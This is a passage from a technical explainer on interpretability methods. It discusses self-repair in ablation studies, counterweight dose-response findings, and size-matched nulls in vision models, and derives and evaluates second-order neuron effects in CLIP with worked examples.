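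Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads by several methods to see which best identified the eight backups. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.603, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the three main heads scored 0.758. Conditional co-ablation, which compares the model with and without those three heads, scored 0.941.

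This result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the AUC dropped to 0.40. They also removed the main three heads and froze others at their original outputs so they couldn't compensate. Freezing the known backups eliminated another 0.57 of the margin, freezing the top eight heads from the new ranking eliminated 0.90, and freezing eight random heads eliminated 0.27, with a wide spread.

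The method requires the user to already know what to remove. Its results are also weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests covering four types of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Repair or a standing counterweight?

The experiments described so far mostly compare an intact network with one that has lost a component. Two points can't show whether a later component switched on at the loss or had been responding in proportion all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied how much of a signal they removed. They gave four instruction-tuned language models pairs of statements, one true and one false but otherwise worded alike, and found one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these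 neurons to a range of values, which they describe by a dose, λ. For a replacement value v,

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the original. The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes the value from the opposite statement.

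Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. Then m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for the false statement. Removing a neuron by setting it to zero can therefore push strongly towards the opposite answer, and with any fixed replacement value, the size of the push varies between pairs of statements.

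At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later neurons and other directions in the weights contributed to the correct verdict. Within the natural range, from −1 to 1, a straight line described most of them:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

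In the intact model (λ = 1), a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5, which works against the correct answer. It contributes nothing at λ = 0.5 and +0.5 at λ = 0. A researcher who saw only the values at λ = 1 and λ = 0 would conclude that an opponent had become a backup when one was needed, even though the same rule produces all three values.

This is a strong argument against describing compensation as an emergency response, but its scope is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and GPT-2's name task. In the name task, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the law, all as counterweights. They also selected for directions that write words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 directions with positive slopes is weak evidence about networks in general. The response also levels off beyond the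 natural range.

The dose account is largely consistent with the measurements but changes the interpretation of the backup heads. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backups' contribution grew step by step as they removed more of the main heads. The backups already contributed 0.57 in total before any removal, so "dormant" is too strong a word for the group. Under either account, removing the earlier component on its own understates its direct contribution.

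Cancellation also occurs in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of language models, the cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. When the researchers removed the contribution, some early layers instead wrote in the direction of the missing vector.

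The correction was selective, with the next layer almost completely reversing some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output and reinforcing others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. GPT-2 showed no such pattern between neighbouring layers, even though it has the best-documented backup heads. Correction by the next layer therefore can't fully explain self-repair.

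Vision transformers may differ, since Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work that found positive similarity between the contributions of these models' layers. If the same holds for CLIP, its layers are less likely to largely cancel each other out, but an average over whole layers could still hide individual neurons that erase other components' contributions.

### Size-matched perturbations in vision models

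There is less evidence from vision models, and it is more about redundancy than active repair. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches as a sequence with a running state. They mean-ablated the blocks one at a time and measured accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images. They used two attention-only models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, as controls.

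Kousar and Zia were concerned that a loss of accuracy might be unrelated to what the block had computed, because some places in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance. Mean ablation adds a perturbation to the residual stream, equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. They compared it with a size-matched null, which adds the same numbers with the channels shuffled. If the ablation adds (3, 0, −1), for instance, the null might add (0, −1, 3). The shuffled perturbation has the same length and enters at the same place, but its direction is no longer related to the block's output.

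In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled perturbations lowered it by nearly as much. Averaged over all blocks, the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. The most damaging single removal, of an attention block in the third of four stages, lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled perturbation for that block lowered it by 1.29. This suggests that the removal did so much damage because the block sits at the model's most fragile position, rather than because it is the most important block, which is how the drop would usually be interpreted.

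In DeiT-Small, by contrast, removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null, and in Swin-T up to 1.0 point more, so the test can detect a loss of content when there is one. MambaVision's low figures partly reflect how little any single removal hurts it. Its ratio of content effects to total damage was 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 but much lower than DeiT-Small's 0.91. DeiT-Small is the closest of these models to CLIP's vision transformer in design, which is mildly reassuring for ablation studies of CLIP, though nobody can infer CLIP's figure from DeiT-Small's.

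Removing all blocks of one type did far more damage than the single removals suggested. This table gives the loss from a joint removal divided by the sum of the losses from single removals:

| Model | All Mamba blocks | All attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| MambaVision-S | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| MambaVision-B | 4.8 | 8.4 |

In MambaVision-T, removing all six attention blocks together caused a loss of 20.6 points, while the losses from removing them one at a time add up to about 3. Part of the excess arises because disturbances in similar directions accumulate. To account for this, Kousar and Zia applied the same shuffle to all blocks of a stage, which keeps their perturbations aligned. The loss from these aligned shuffles was only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their single effects, so most of the excess depends on what the blocks compute. For pairs of neighbouring blocks,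 however, aligned shuffles reproduced most of the extra damage.

Kousar and Zia call this compensation, but the saturation example shows that such an excess can arise without any block changing its behaviour, if several blocks already carry the same information. Their experiment doesn't distinguish this redundancy from repair. It also can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth, because all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks in every stage that has both.

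Metrics sometimes gave misleading results in the same study. Removing the last attention block of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.23 points but raised the average probability of the correct class. Kousar and Zia therefore also recorded the rank of the correct class among the thousand scores, which doesn't change when all scores grow or shrink by the same factor. By that measure, most of the differences in probability between real ablations and nulls were changes in confidence that didn't reorder the classes.

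### Suppressing heads in CLIP

Suppressing a component can improve CLIP's results. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, suppressed each of the 144 attention heads in a Chinese version of CLIP in turn and measured how well the model found the right image for a caption. The best single suppression raised mean recall, the average of the success rates within the top one, top five and top ten results, from 79.9 to 81.1.

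This figure is the highest of 144 results on one validation set, so it probably overstates what the same change would do elsewhere. But the broader finding held on a separate test set, where suppressing all the heads that had individually hurt performance on the validation set raised mean recall from 81.1 to 82.6.

The method reduces the heads' attention to image tokens rather than removing the heads. It multiplies a head's attention weights on image tokens by 0.1, then rescales all its weights to sum to 1. If the weights were 0.2 on the class token and 0.8 in total on image tokens, they become about 0.71 and 0.29. The head still writes to the residual stream, but mostly from the class token.

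A head may still be useful even if removing it improves performance. Lin and colleagues also searched for combinations of heads to suppress, using a thousand image-caption pairs from the COCO dataset. On a different benchmark, suppressing one such combination raised the rate of correct first results from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for other kinds of images. Heads that hurt performance on natural images apparently help with some of the others. An ablation effect close to zero could likewise be the average of a gain on some images and a loss on others.

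None of these vision experiments ablates individual neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues do so in CLIP, where they compare each neuron's total effect with its second-order effect.

### Removing groups and random subsets

If single removals miss what components share, the natural response is to remove several at once. For two neurons, the interaction is

I(a, b) = loss without both − loss without a − loss without b

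In the saturation example this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, whereas it is 0 for two neurons that contribute independently. Testing every pair is impractical because the 36,864 neurons of ViT-B/32 form about 679 million pairs. Shared information may also involve far more than two neurons.

Researchers therefore have to choose groups in advance, for example by layer, type or suspected function. The result then describes the group's effect but not how much each member contributed. Removing a larger group also pushes the network further from its normal operation, which makes a control such as the size-matched null more important.

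Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024) take a different approach in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They remove many random subsets of components, record the output each time, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which components were present:

output ≈ b + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …

Here kⱼ is 1 if component j was present and 0 if not, and the fitted weight wⱼ is the component's attribution. Each component is tested with many different combinations of the others removed, so the effect of a duplicate or backup can appear.

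In the saturation example, suppose each neuron is absent half the time, independently of the other. When neuron a is present, the output is always 1. When a is absent, the output is 1 if b is present and 0 if it isn't, so it averages 0.5. The weight of a is the difference between these two averages, 0.5, and b gets the same weight, whereas removing one neuron at a time gave both zero.

The method can also distinguish repair from erasure. In both networks from the start of this section, the neuron that adds 10 to the class score gets a weight of 6.5 under the same random removals, but the later component gets +3.5 in the network with repair and −3.5 in the one with erasure.

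These weights depend on how many components are removed at a time. If each neuron in the saturation example is removed only 10% of the time, the output without a averages 0.9, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The linear model can also fit poorly. At a removal rate of one half, it predicts an output of 1.25 with both neurons present, although the true output never exceeds 1. The fitted weights should therefore be tested on new random removals, as Shah and colleagues do. With tens of thousands of neurons, a stable fit also takes many runs. Even a good fit describes the average behaviour of partly disabled networks, in which a component may matter more or less than in the intact network.

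## How is a neuron's effect through later attention heads calculated?

The second-order method calculates how much of CLIP's image vector comes from one neuron's output, passed to the class token by a later attention head. Gandelsman and colleagues run CLIP on an image, record the activations and attention weights, and calculate the contribution from these, without removing anything from the network.

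The calculation starts from the decomposition by head and position, then splits zᵢ, the token's vector at the head's input. This vector is the sum of the original patch vector and everything that earlier blocks added to that token. One term in the sum comes from the neuron, so part of the head's contribution, P · aᵢWzᵢ, can be attributed to the neuron.

### From one activation to the image vector

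Leaving layer normalization aside for now, the derivation for a neuron in layer l and a head in a later layer l′ has five steps:

1. The neuron writes pᵢw to token i. Its non-linearity has already acted by this point, so pᵢ is just a recorded number.
2. The head multiplies the token's vector by its value-output matrix W. Since this is a linear operation, the neuron's part becomes pᵢWw, whatever else the token holds.
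3. The head weights each token by aᵢ and adds up the results, which puts (Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ)Ww into the class token.
4. The projection matrix P carries this into the joint space as (Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ)PWw.
5. Adding up these vectors over all heads in all later layers gives the second-order effect.

For an image I, the whole formula is

φ(I) = Σ_l′ Σ_h s(l′, h, I) · d(l′, h)

where

s(l′, h, I) = Σᵢ aᵢ(l′, h, I) · pᵢ(I)

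d(l′, h) = P · W(l′, h) · w

The first factor, s, is a single number that depends on the image. It is large when the neuron is strongly active on the tokens that the head attends to. The second factor, d, is a vector of 512 numbers that depends only on the model's weights, so a researcher can calculate it without images and compare it directly with text vectors.

The sum over tokens includes the class token, because later heads also take the neuron's output at that token as input. With the layers of ViT-B/32 numbered from 0 to 11, a neuron in layer 8 is followed by three attention layers with 36 heads in total. Its second-order effect is therefore a sum of 36 heads × 50 tokens = 1,800 terms along 36 directions. A neuron in layer 11 has no attention layer after it, so its second-order effect is zero by definition and it has only a direct effect.

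### A worked example

Suppose an image has two patches, and two heads, A and B, follow the neuron. The neuron's activations on the class token and the two patches are (0, 2, 0.5). Head A attends to these three tokens with weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and head B with weights (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). After projection, the neuron's signal comes out of head A along (1, 0) and out of head B along (0.2, 0.8).

For head A, the attention-weighted activation is 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.45. For head B, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. The second-order effect is

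1.45 · (1, 0) + 0.35 · (0.2, 0.8) = (1.52, 0.28)

The direct effect is zero, since the neuron is inactive on the class token. Now suppose that in another image the two patches trade places, so that the activations are (0, 0.5, 2), while both heads attend as before:

| Activations | s for head A | s for head B | Direct effect | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0.5) | 1.45 | 0.35 | (0, 0) | (1.52, 0.28) |
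| (0, 0.5, 2) | 0.55 | 0.65 | (0, 0) | (0.68, 0.52) |

In the toy space where "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), the neuron favours "dog" by 1.24 in the first image but by only 0.16 in the second, even though it is equally active overall in both. The effect differs because head A attends mostly to the first patch, while head B gives more weight to the second.

### Each path has a fixed direction

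The image can change only the amount of signal along any single path from a neuron through one head to the output. This amount can be slightly negative because GELU can output small negative values, in which case the path's contribution reverses direction. Apart from such reversals, the neuron's total effect can change direction only when the heads' relative contributions change. In the example, the total effect is about 10 degrees from the "dog" axis in the first image and about 37 degrees in the second, although each head's direction is the same in both.

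The total can point in the same direction even when the image changes. If head B had the same attention weights as head A, both heads would carry 1.45 units in the first image and 0.55 in the second. The totals would be (1.74, 1.16) and (0.66, 0.44), which point in the same direction. The direction also stays nearly fixed if one head carries most of the signal or if all the heads write in similar directions. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one overall direction, and whether the neurons in CLIP come close to having one has to be measured.

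The convolutional version of CLIP provides a simpler case. Its residual stream isn't a plain sum, because a non-linearity (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) follows every residual connection. But the last step is a single attention layer, called attention pooling, whose output for the class token is the image vector. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the image vector as a sum over neurons, heads and tokens, where a neuron is one channel of the last convolutional block:

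image vector = Σₙ Σ_h Σᵢ aᵢ(h) · zᵢ(n) · W(n, h)

Here zᵢ(n) is the value of channel n on token i, and W(n, h) is the row of head h's value-output matrix for that channel. This row is already in the joint space, so it takes the place of d.

Bu and Gandelsman report from experiments that one direction is enough to approximate each neuron-head pair, with no loss of ImageNet accuracy. Their formula already implies this, because every token's contribution for a given pair is a multiple of the same row, so the sum must be too. The experiment is a useful check on the implementation, but its result was expected. They make a more substantial criticism of the neuron as a unit, arguing that adding up its contributions over all heads mixes several directions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

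### Path expansion

The idea behind the formula comes from work on language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They wrote each model as a product with one factor per layer, then multiplied it out into a sum with one term per path from input to output, a method they call the path expansion trick.

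Ordinary arithmetic is enough to show how it works. Suppose one block multiplies its input by 2, the next multiplies its input by 3, and each adds its result to the residual stream. An input x becomes

(1 + 3)(1 + 2)x = x + 2x + 3x + 6x

The four terms on the right correspond to the path that bypasses both blocks, the path through the first block only, the path through the second only, and the path through both. In a transformer, matrices replace the numbers.

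An attention head isn't linear, because its attention weights depend on its input. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording every head's attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, and the expansion is exact. The second-order formula also holds the attention weights fixed, by treating aᵢ as a given number. Attribution graphs for text-generating models hold them fixed too.

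An attention head computes query and key vectors from the tokens, and these determine which tokens it attends to. Its value-output matrix determines what information it moves from those tokens. The formula holds the attention weights fixed, so it includes the neuron's effect through the value-output matrix but not its effect on where the head attends.

CLIP has MLP blocks, which Elhage and colleagues left out of the models they analyzed, an omission they described as a major gap. They explain that path expansion can't continue through an MLP block because its non-linearity prevents the output from being split into separate parts. Gandelsman and colleagues avoid this problem by starting at the neuron's recorded activation, just after the non-linearity, and following only paths to the output that pass through no other MLP block.

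The two papers use different names for a path through one attention head. Elhage and colleagues count attention heads, so a path through one head is "first order" and a path through two heads in succession is "second order". The CLIP work calls the neuron's direct path "first-order" and the path through one head "second-order".

### Layer normalization

A signal on a second-order path passes through two normalization steps. The encoder normalizes each token before a head reads it, and it normalizes the final class token before the projection. In both cases, layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each number by a learned weight γ, and adds a learned offset β. Gandelsman and colleagues treat this as a scaling plus a constant:

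LN(x) = A ∗ x + B, with A = γ/σ and B = β − μγ/σ

The symbol ∗ means multiplication number by number, and a tiny safety term in the denominator is left out here. As in the decomposition by head, μ and σ keep their values from the normal run. The scaling A applies to each neuron's signal separately, and the convention for the constant B is again an equal split, here among all the neurons that could have contributed. For a head in layer 10 of ViT-B/32, these are the 30,720 neurons in layers 0 to 9. With both steps included, the direction d = PWw becomes

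P(A ∗ W(A′ ∗ w + B′/c′) + B/c)

where A′ and B′ belong to the normalization before the head, A and B to the one before the projection, and c′ and c are the numbers of neurons that share each constant.

Dividing the constant differently would change the credits. Suppose a token's vector is (5, 1, 5, 1), the sum of (2, 0, 0, 0) from a neuron and (3, 1, 5, 1) from a second component. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the normalized vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). Scaling turns the neuron's part into (1, 0, 0, 0), and the constant to be divided is −1.5 in every position. Splitting the constant equally between the two components gives the neuron a credit of (0.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75).

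Elhage and colleagues instead subtract each component's own mean, which works because subtracting the mean is a linear operation. The neuron's part has a mean of 0.5, which leaves (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) before scaling and (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) after it. Both methods produce the same total for the two components but divide it differently. With 30,720 neurons, the equal split gives each one a share of the constant close to zero, which leaves the neuron with almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0). The difference between the two methods then depends on the mean of the numbers in w, and the methods nearly agree if that mean is zero.

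The choice makes little difference for most of the experiments. Gandelsman and colleagues note that most of the added terms are constant biases, and mean ablation is unaffected by anything that is the same for every image. But their printed formula also multiplies each neuron's share of the constant by its activation, so the shares aren't strictly constant. The discrepancy should be small because the constant is divided among so many neurons.

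The claim that d depends only on the weights also needs qualifying, because normalization divides by σ, which varies between images and tokens. Since σ is a single number, dividing by it changes the length of a path's contribution but not its direction, apart from the small shares of the constants. This scaling could also be counted as part of s. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through the same normalization step, and caution that it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

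### What the formula leaves out

A neuron that writes to a patch token can change how much a later head attends to that patch, but the formula doesn't count this as part of the neuron's effect. Suppose that in the worked example, head A gives the first patch a weight of 0.7 only because the neuron wrote there, and would otherwise give it 0.1. Suppose also that other components have written 5 units of "dog" to the patch, in a form that head A passes on unchanged. The neuron is then responsible for an extra 0.6 × 5 = 3 units of "dog" reaching the output, minus whatever the head would have drawn from the other tokens instead. The formula attributes these 3 units to the components that wrote them, so the neuron's calculated effect stays at (1.52, 0.28).

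The two-layer language models studied by Elhage and colleagues show how much effects on later attention patterns can matter. Some second-layer heads use an earlier occurrence of the current word to predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They can locate the right position only because a first-layer head adds information about the previous word to each position, and their keys use that information. Paths that carry content through two heads in succession made little difference to the model's predictions. An account restricted to such paths would therefore miss most of what the first-layer head contributes to the second layer, even though the mechanism depends on it. This doesn't show that CLIP's neurons work the same way, but it does mean that effects on attention can't be assumed to be minor. Gandelsman and colleagues leave these effects to future work, and note that studying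 them could reveal neurons that change attention patterns.

A neuron's output can also change the activations of neurons in later MLP blocks. These paths are hard to include because credit for a non-linear response can be divided among its inputs in more than one way. If a later neuron outputs max(0, a + b), with a = 2 from the neuron under study and b = −1 from another source, its output is 1. Without a it would be 0, so a appears to contribute 1. If b had been 0, the same a would have contributed 2.

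The formula includes only paths that pass through a single later attention head. It leaves out longer paths, such as one where a head in layer 9 moves the neuron's signal from one patch to another and a head in layer 10 then moves it to the class token. Such paths could be included, since they are also linear once the attention weights are fixed. Descriptions of the method as following a neuron through "all the consecutive attention heads" mean that the sum covers every later head one at a time, not that it includes paths through several heads.

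A neuron in layer 8 has 60 routes that the direct and second-order effects don't cover. Four pass through two or three attention blocks and no MLP block, and the other 56 pass through at least one MLP block. These counts don't measure importance, since a long route may carry almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure the combined effect of all routes with a given number of heads, by running the model repeatedly with recorded attention weights and feeding each head's saved output into the next run. In their two-layer model, routes through two heads mattered little, but they suspected such routes would matter more in larger models.

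The formula treats each neuron's activation as given, but one neuron's activation may depend on another's. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a neuron that writes towards "dog" may not activate if a different neuron is writing towards "frog". The sum of two neurons' second-order effects describes an image on which both were active, but it doesn't predict what would happen on a new image designed to activate both.

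The convolutional model avoids some of these gaps. No MLP block or second attention layer follows its attention pooling, so the sum over neurons, heads and tokens accounts for the whole image vector. However, every active channel still affects where the heads attend, because the class token starts as the average of the image tokens.

### An account of the intact network

A neuron's second-order effect is the part of later attention heads' contributions to the image vector that came from that neuron. Suppose head A contributes (3, 1) to the image vector, of which (1.45, 0) is signal from the neuron in the worked example. The remaining (1.55, 1) comes from other neurons, earlier heads, and the patches themselves. Adding a neuron's second-order effect to the direct effects of the heads that carried it would count the same signal twice. The second-order effects of all neurons also don't add up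 to everything the heads contribute, because neurons aren't the only components that write to the tokens.

The calculation leaves every component in place, so later components have no missing component to compensate for. Self-repair therefore can't mask a neuron's second-order effect as it can mask the total effect. However, the formula doesn't measure what would happen without the neuron. In the earlier examples of repair and erasure, a neuron added 10 points to a class score and had a total effect of 3. If those points had reached the output through an attention head, the second-order effect would have been 10 in both networks, including the one where a later component always subtracts 7 of them. A large second-order effect shows that the neuron's signal reached the class token, but another component may have cancelled it there.

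A very restricted form of path patching would give the same number. An experimenter would delete the neuron's signal from what each later head moves, keep every attention weight and normalization scale at its recorded value, and pass the change straight to the output. Every step is then linear, so the change would equal φ exactly. The total effect, by contrast, describes the network with the neuron removed and the attention weights and scales free to change in response.

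In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit the second-order method with revealing each unit's "causal semantic influence", in contrast to methods that label a neuron by the images that activate it. The contrast is fair, since the formula follows operations that the network performs, and a neuron that is active but writes nothing a later head can use would score zero. However, the formula does not test whether changing the neuron would change the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues test that in their own method by scaling the selected units or adding a constant to them, then running the rest of the model.

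### What it costs to compute

Calculating second-order effects also takes little compute for a method that covers tens of thousands of neurons. The effects of all neurons on an image can be calculated from the activations and attention weights of a single run. By contrast, to find the total effect of every neuron in ViT-B/32 on 5,000 images, an experimenter would have to recompute the later layers once for each neuron and image, or about 184 million times.

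The direction for each of the model's about 2.4 million pairs of a neuron and a later head needs to be calculated only once. For each new image, summing over the tokens first leaves one number per pair. Storing φ as a full vector takes more space. For the 3,072 neurons of layer 9 and 5,000 images, the vectors contain about 7.9 billion numbers, compared with about 370 million for storing one number for each of the 24 later heads.

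Gandelsman and colleagues trained no new model for the method and ran all their experiments on one A100 GPU. They used about 5,000 ImageNet images, and the running time was proportional to the number of images and to the time CLIP takes to process each one. The longest experiment, which mean-ablated the second-order effects of ViT-L/14 layer by layer, took five days.

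## What did the measurements of second-order effects in CLIP find?

Gandelsman and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested how much CLIP's accuracy depends on second-order effects by mean-ablating them one layer at a time, replacing them with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set. The main model was OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

Each ablation covered all 3,072 neurons of a layer at once. With φₙ(I) for the effect of neuron n on image I, and φ̄ₙ for its average, the new image vector is

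image vector − Σₙ (φₙ(I) − φ̄ₙ)

In the toy space where "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), suppose an image has the vector (4, 3) and a layer has two neurons. The first neuron contributes (1.5, 0.2) to this image and (0.3, 0.2) on average. The second contributes (0.4, 0.6) to this image and (0.4, 0.7) on average. Ablating the layer subtracts the deviations from these averages, (1.2, 0) and (0, −0.1), from the image vector. The result is (2.8, 3.1), which changes the label from "dog" to "cat".

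### The effects concentrate in layers 8 to 10

Accuracy fell most when Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the second-order effects of neurons in layers 8 to 10. These neurons come just before the attention layers with the strongest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. The two results are consistent because a neuron's second-order effect is always part of a later attention head's direct effect.

Neurons in earlier layers may be important even though their second-order effects are small. Second-order effects cover three of the 64 routes from a layer 8 neuron to the output, but only 11 of about 4.2 million from a layer 0 neuron. An early neuron may affect the output mostly by activating later neurons, an effect the formula leaves out. The experiment therefore finds the neurons whose output reaches the image vector through a single head, which may not be the neurons CLIP depends on most.

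In ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effects extended over more layers. This model has 24 layers instead of 12, so each layer may account for less of the result. But the version tested was also trained on different data, the LAION dataset, so size may not be the only reason. This check used a tenth of the validation images.

### Each neuron matters for few images

In the next experiment, the researchers ablated each neuron's effect on some images by replacing it with its average, choosing the images by the norm (length) of φ. Ablating the effect wherever its norm was small hardly changed accuracy, but ablating it only on the 100 images where its norm was largest caused a significant drop. They conclude that each neuron has a significant second-order effect on less than 2% of images. The exact cut-off is slightly unclear, because 100 images would be 2% of 5,000 but only 0.2% of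 the full validation set of 50,000.

The important images differ from neuron to neuron. If every neuron in a layer mattered for 2% of images, an average image would have about 61 important neurons out of 3,072. Separately, the researchers looked for layer 9 neurons whose effect on an image had a norm above the 98th percentile across ImageNet, and found between 29 and 59 for each image they present. These counts depend largely on the cut-off, but they suggest that a researcher may need to examine only a few dozen neurons to explain what one layer contributed to CLIP's representation of a particular photograph.

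Two percent of ImageNet is as many images as 20 of its 1,000 classes contain, so a neuron this selective could still respond to several unrelated kinds of object. The experiment also applied the same rule to all neurons in a layer together, so a minority of them could matter for many more images without much effect on the overall accuracy.

Selecting by norm could also miss neurons that are informative when they have no effect. Suppose a neuron adds (2, 0) to most images and nothing to photographs of cats. Its effect has the smallest norm on the cats, where it differs most from the average. If many neurons worked this way, averaging the small effects should have reduced accuracy. It didn't, so such neurons probably contribute little to ImageNet classification through second-order effects.

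All these ablations followed the same trends on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The researchers tested layers 8 to 10 on this set. So the pattern doesn't depend on ordinary photographs, although ImageNet-R's classes all come from ImageNet.

### One direction is enough for classification

A neuron in layer 9 has 24 attention heads after it, each with its own fixed direction, so its second-order effect can vary along up to 24 independent directions.

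To find out whether one direction would do, Gandelsman and colleagues collected each neuron's largest effects and calculated their first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They then used the approximation

φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

where r is this direction, x(I) measures how much of the neuron's effect on the image lies along it, and b is the neuron's average effect. For each layer, replacing the second-order effects of all its neurons with these approximations caused a negligible drop in accuracy. The result also held for ViT-L/14 and for a different initial set of images.

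This gives each neuron a single vector in the joint space, which researchers can compare with text. However, the approximation has passed tests only with the rest of the image vector left intact. Small errors in one layer might add up if all layers were approximated together.

One direction per neuron works less well in the convolutional version of CLIP, where Bu and Gandelsman found that it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy was 69.0% with two directions and 70.0% with four. This test was more demanding because the neurons' contributions make up the entire image vector in that model. The lower accuracy may reflect this as well as a real difference between the two designs.

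### How accuracy survives the loss of half the variance

In layer 9 of ViT-B/32, the first principal component explains 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects. If the variance were spread equally across 24 directions, each would explain 4.2%. Approximating the effects with only the first component therefore discards about half of the variance, but leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, and much of the discarded variation may not affect that. Suppose the toy space has a third dimension, at right angles to both "dog" and "cat". If a neuron's effect varies only slightly more along the "dog" axis than along the third axis, the first principal component explains little more than half the variance, but discarding the rest doesn't change the margin between "dog" and "cat". With a thousand classes in 512 dimensions, few directions are completely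 irrelevant, but an error still changes the prediction only if it is large enough, and in the right direction, to put another class first.

Errors from different neurons can also partly cancel. Suppose 60 neurons each contribute one unit in a shared direction, and the approximation of each neuron has an error of one unit in a random direction. For a single neuron, the error is as large as the signal. For all 60, the signals sum to 60 units, while the errors sum to only about √60 ≈ 7.7. Real neurons write in many directions, so the improvement would be smaller, but an approximation can still be much better for a whole layer than for its individual neurons.

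The test also limits how much accuracy the approximation can lose, because accuracy is still 29.6% after ablating all of layer 9's second-order effects, and the approximation keeps each neuron's average effect and its variation along the main direction. The high accuracy therefore supports using one direction to summarize what a layer's neurons contribute to classification. It is weaker evidence that the direction describes any particular neuron well, and a neuron's minor directions could still matter for tasks other than ImageNet classification.

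### The comparison with total effects

Gandelsman and colleagues also compared second-order effects with total effects in layer 9 of ViT-B/32. They give the accuracies after ablation. The intact model's usual zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 63.2%, which allows an estimate of the drops:

| Effect ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Drop from 63.2% | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
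| Total | 52.3% | 10.9 points | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 33.6 points | 48.2% |

The baseline depends somewhat on the wording of the text prompts, so the drops could be off by about a point. The 22.7-point difference between the two ablations doesn't depend on the baseline.

The researchers attribute the smaller drop for total effects to self-repair. They consider the larger drop an advantage of the second-order method because the method uncovers functions that self-repair hides. They also consider the higher share of variance an advantage because an effect that varies mainly along one direction is easier to model and describe.

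Gandelsman and colleagues' more general argument against total effects, given on their project page, is that ablating neurons individually reveals little because many neurons encode the same concept. This redundancy is a good reason not to rely on single ablations, but it can't explain the difference in the table if the ablation covered the whole layer. Two neurons in layer 9 that both encode "dog" can't compensate for each other when both are set to their averages.

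The difference must come from what only the total effect includes, which is the neurons' other routes to the output and the responses of later components. Copies of the information in other layers don't explain it either, because they make layer 9 look less important under both ablations. If layer 8 also writes "dog" and nothing responds to the ablation, layer 8's signal remains in the image vector in both cases.

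This reasoning assumes that Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all of the layer's activations together and recomputed the later layers once. The paper's phrase "mean-ablating layer 9" suggests this, but the paper also describes simultaneously ablating all the effects from a layer. If they instead measured each neuron's total effect separately and then ablated the sum, redundancy within the layer could have reduced the drop. The instructions published with their code cover the second-order ablation and the one-direction approximation but list no script for total effects.

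### A larger drop is not necessarily a better attribution

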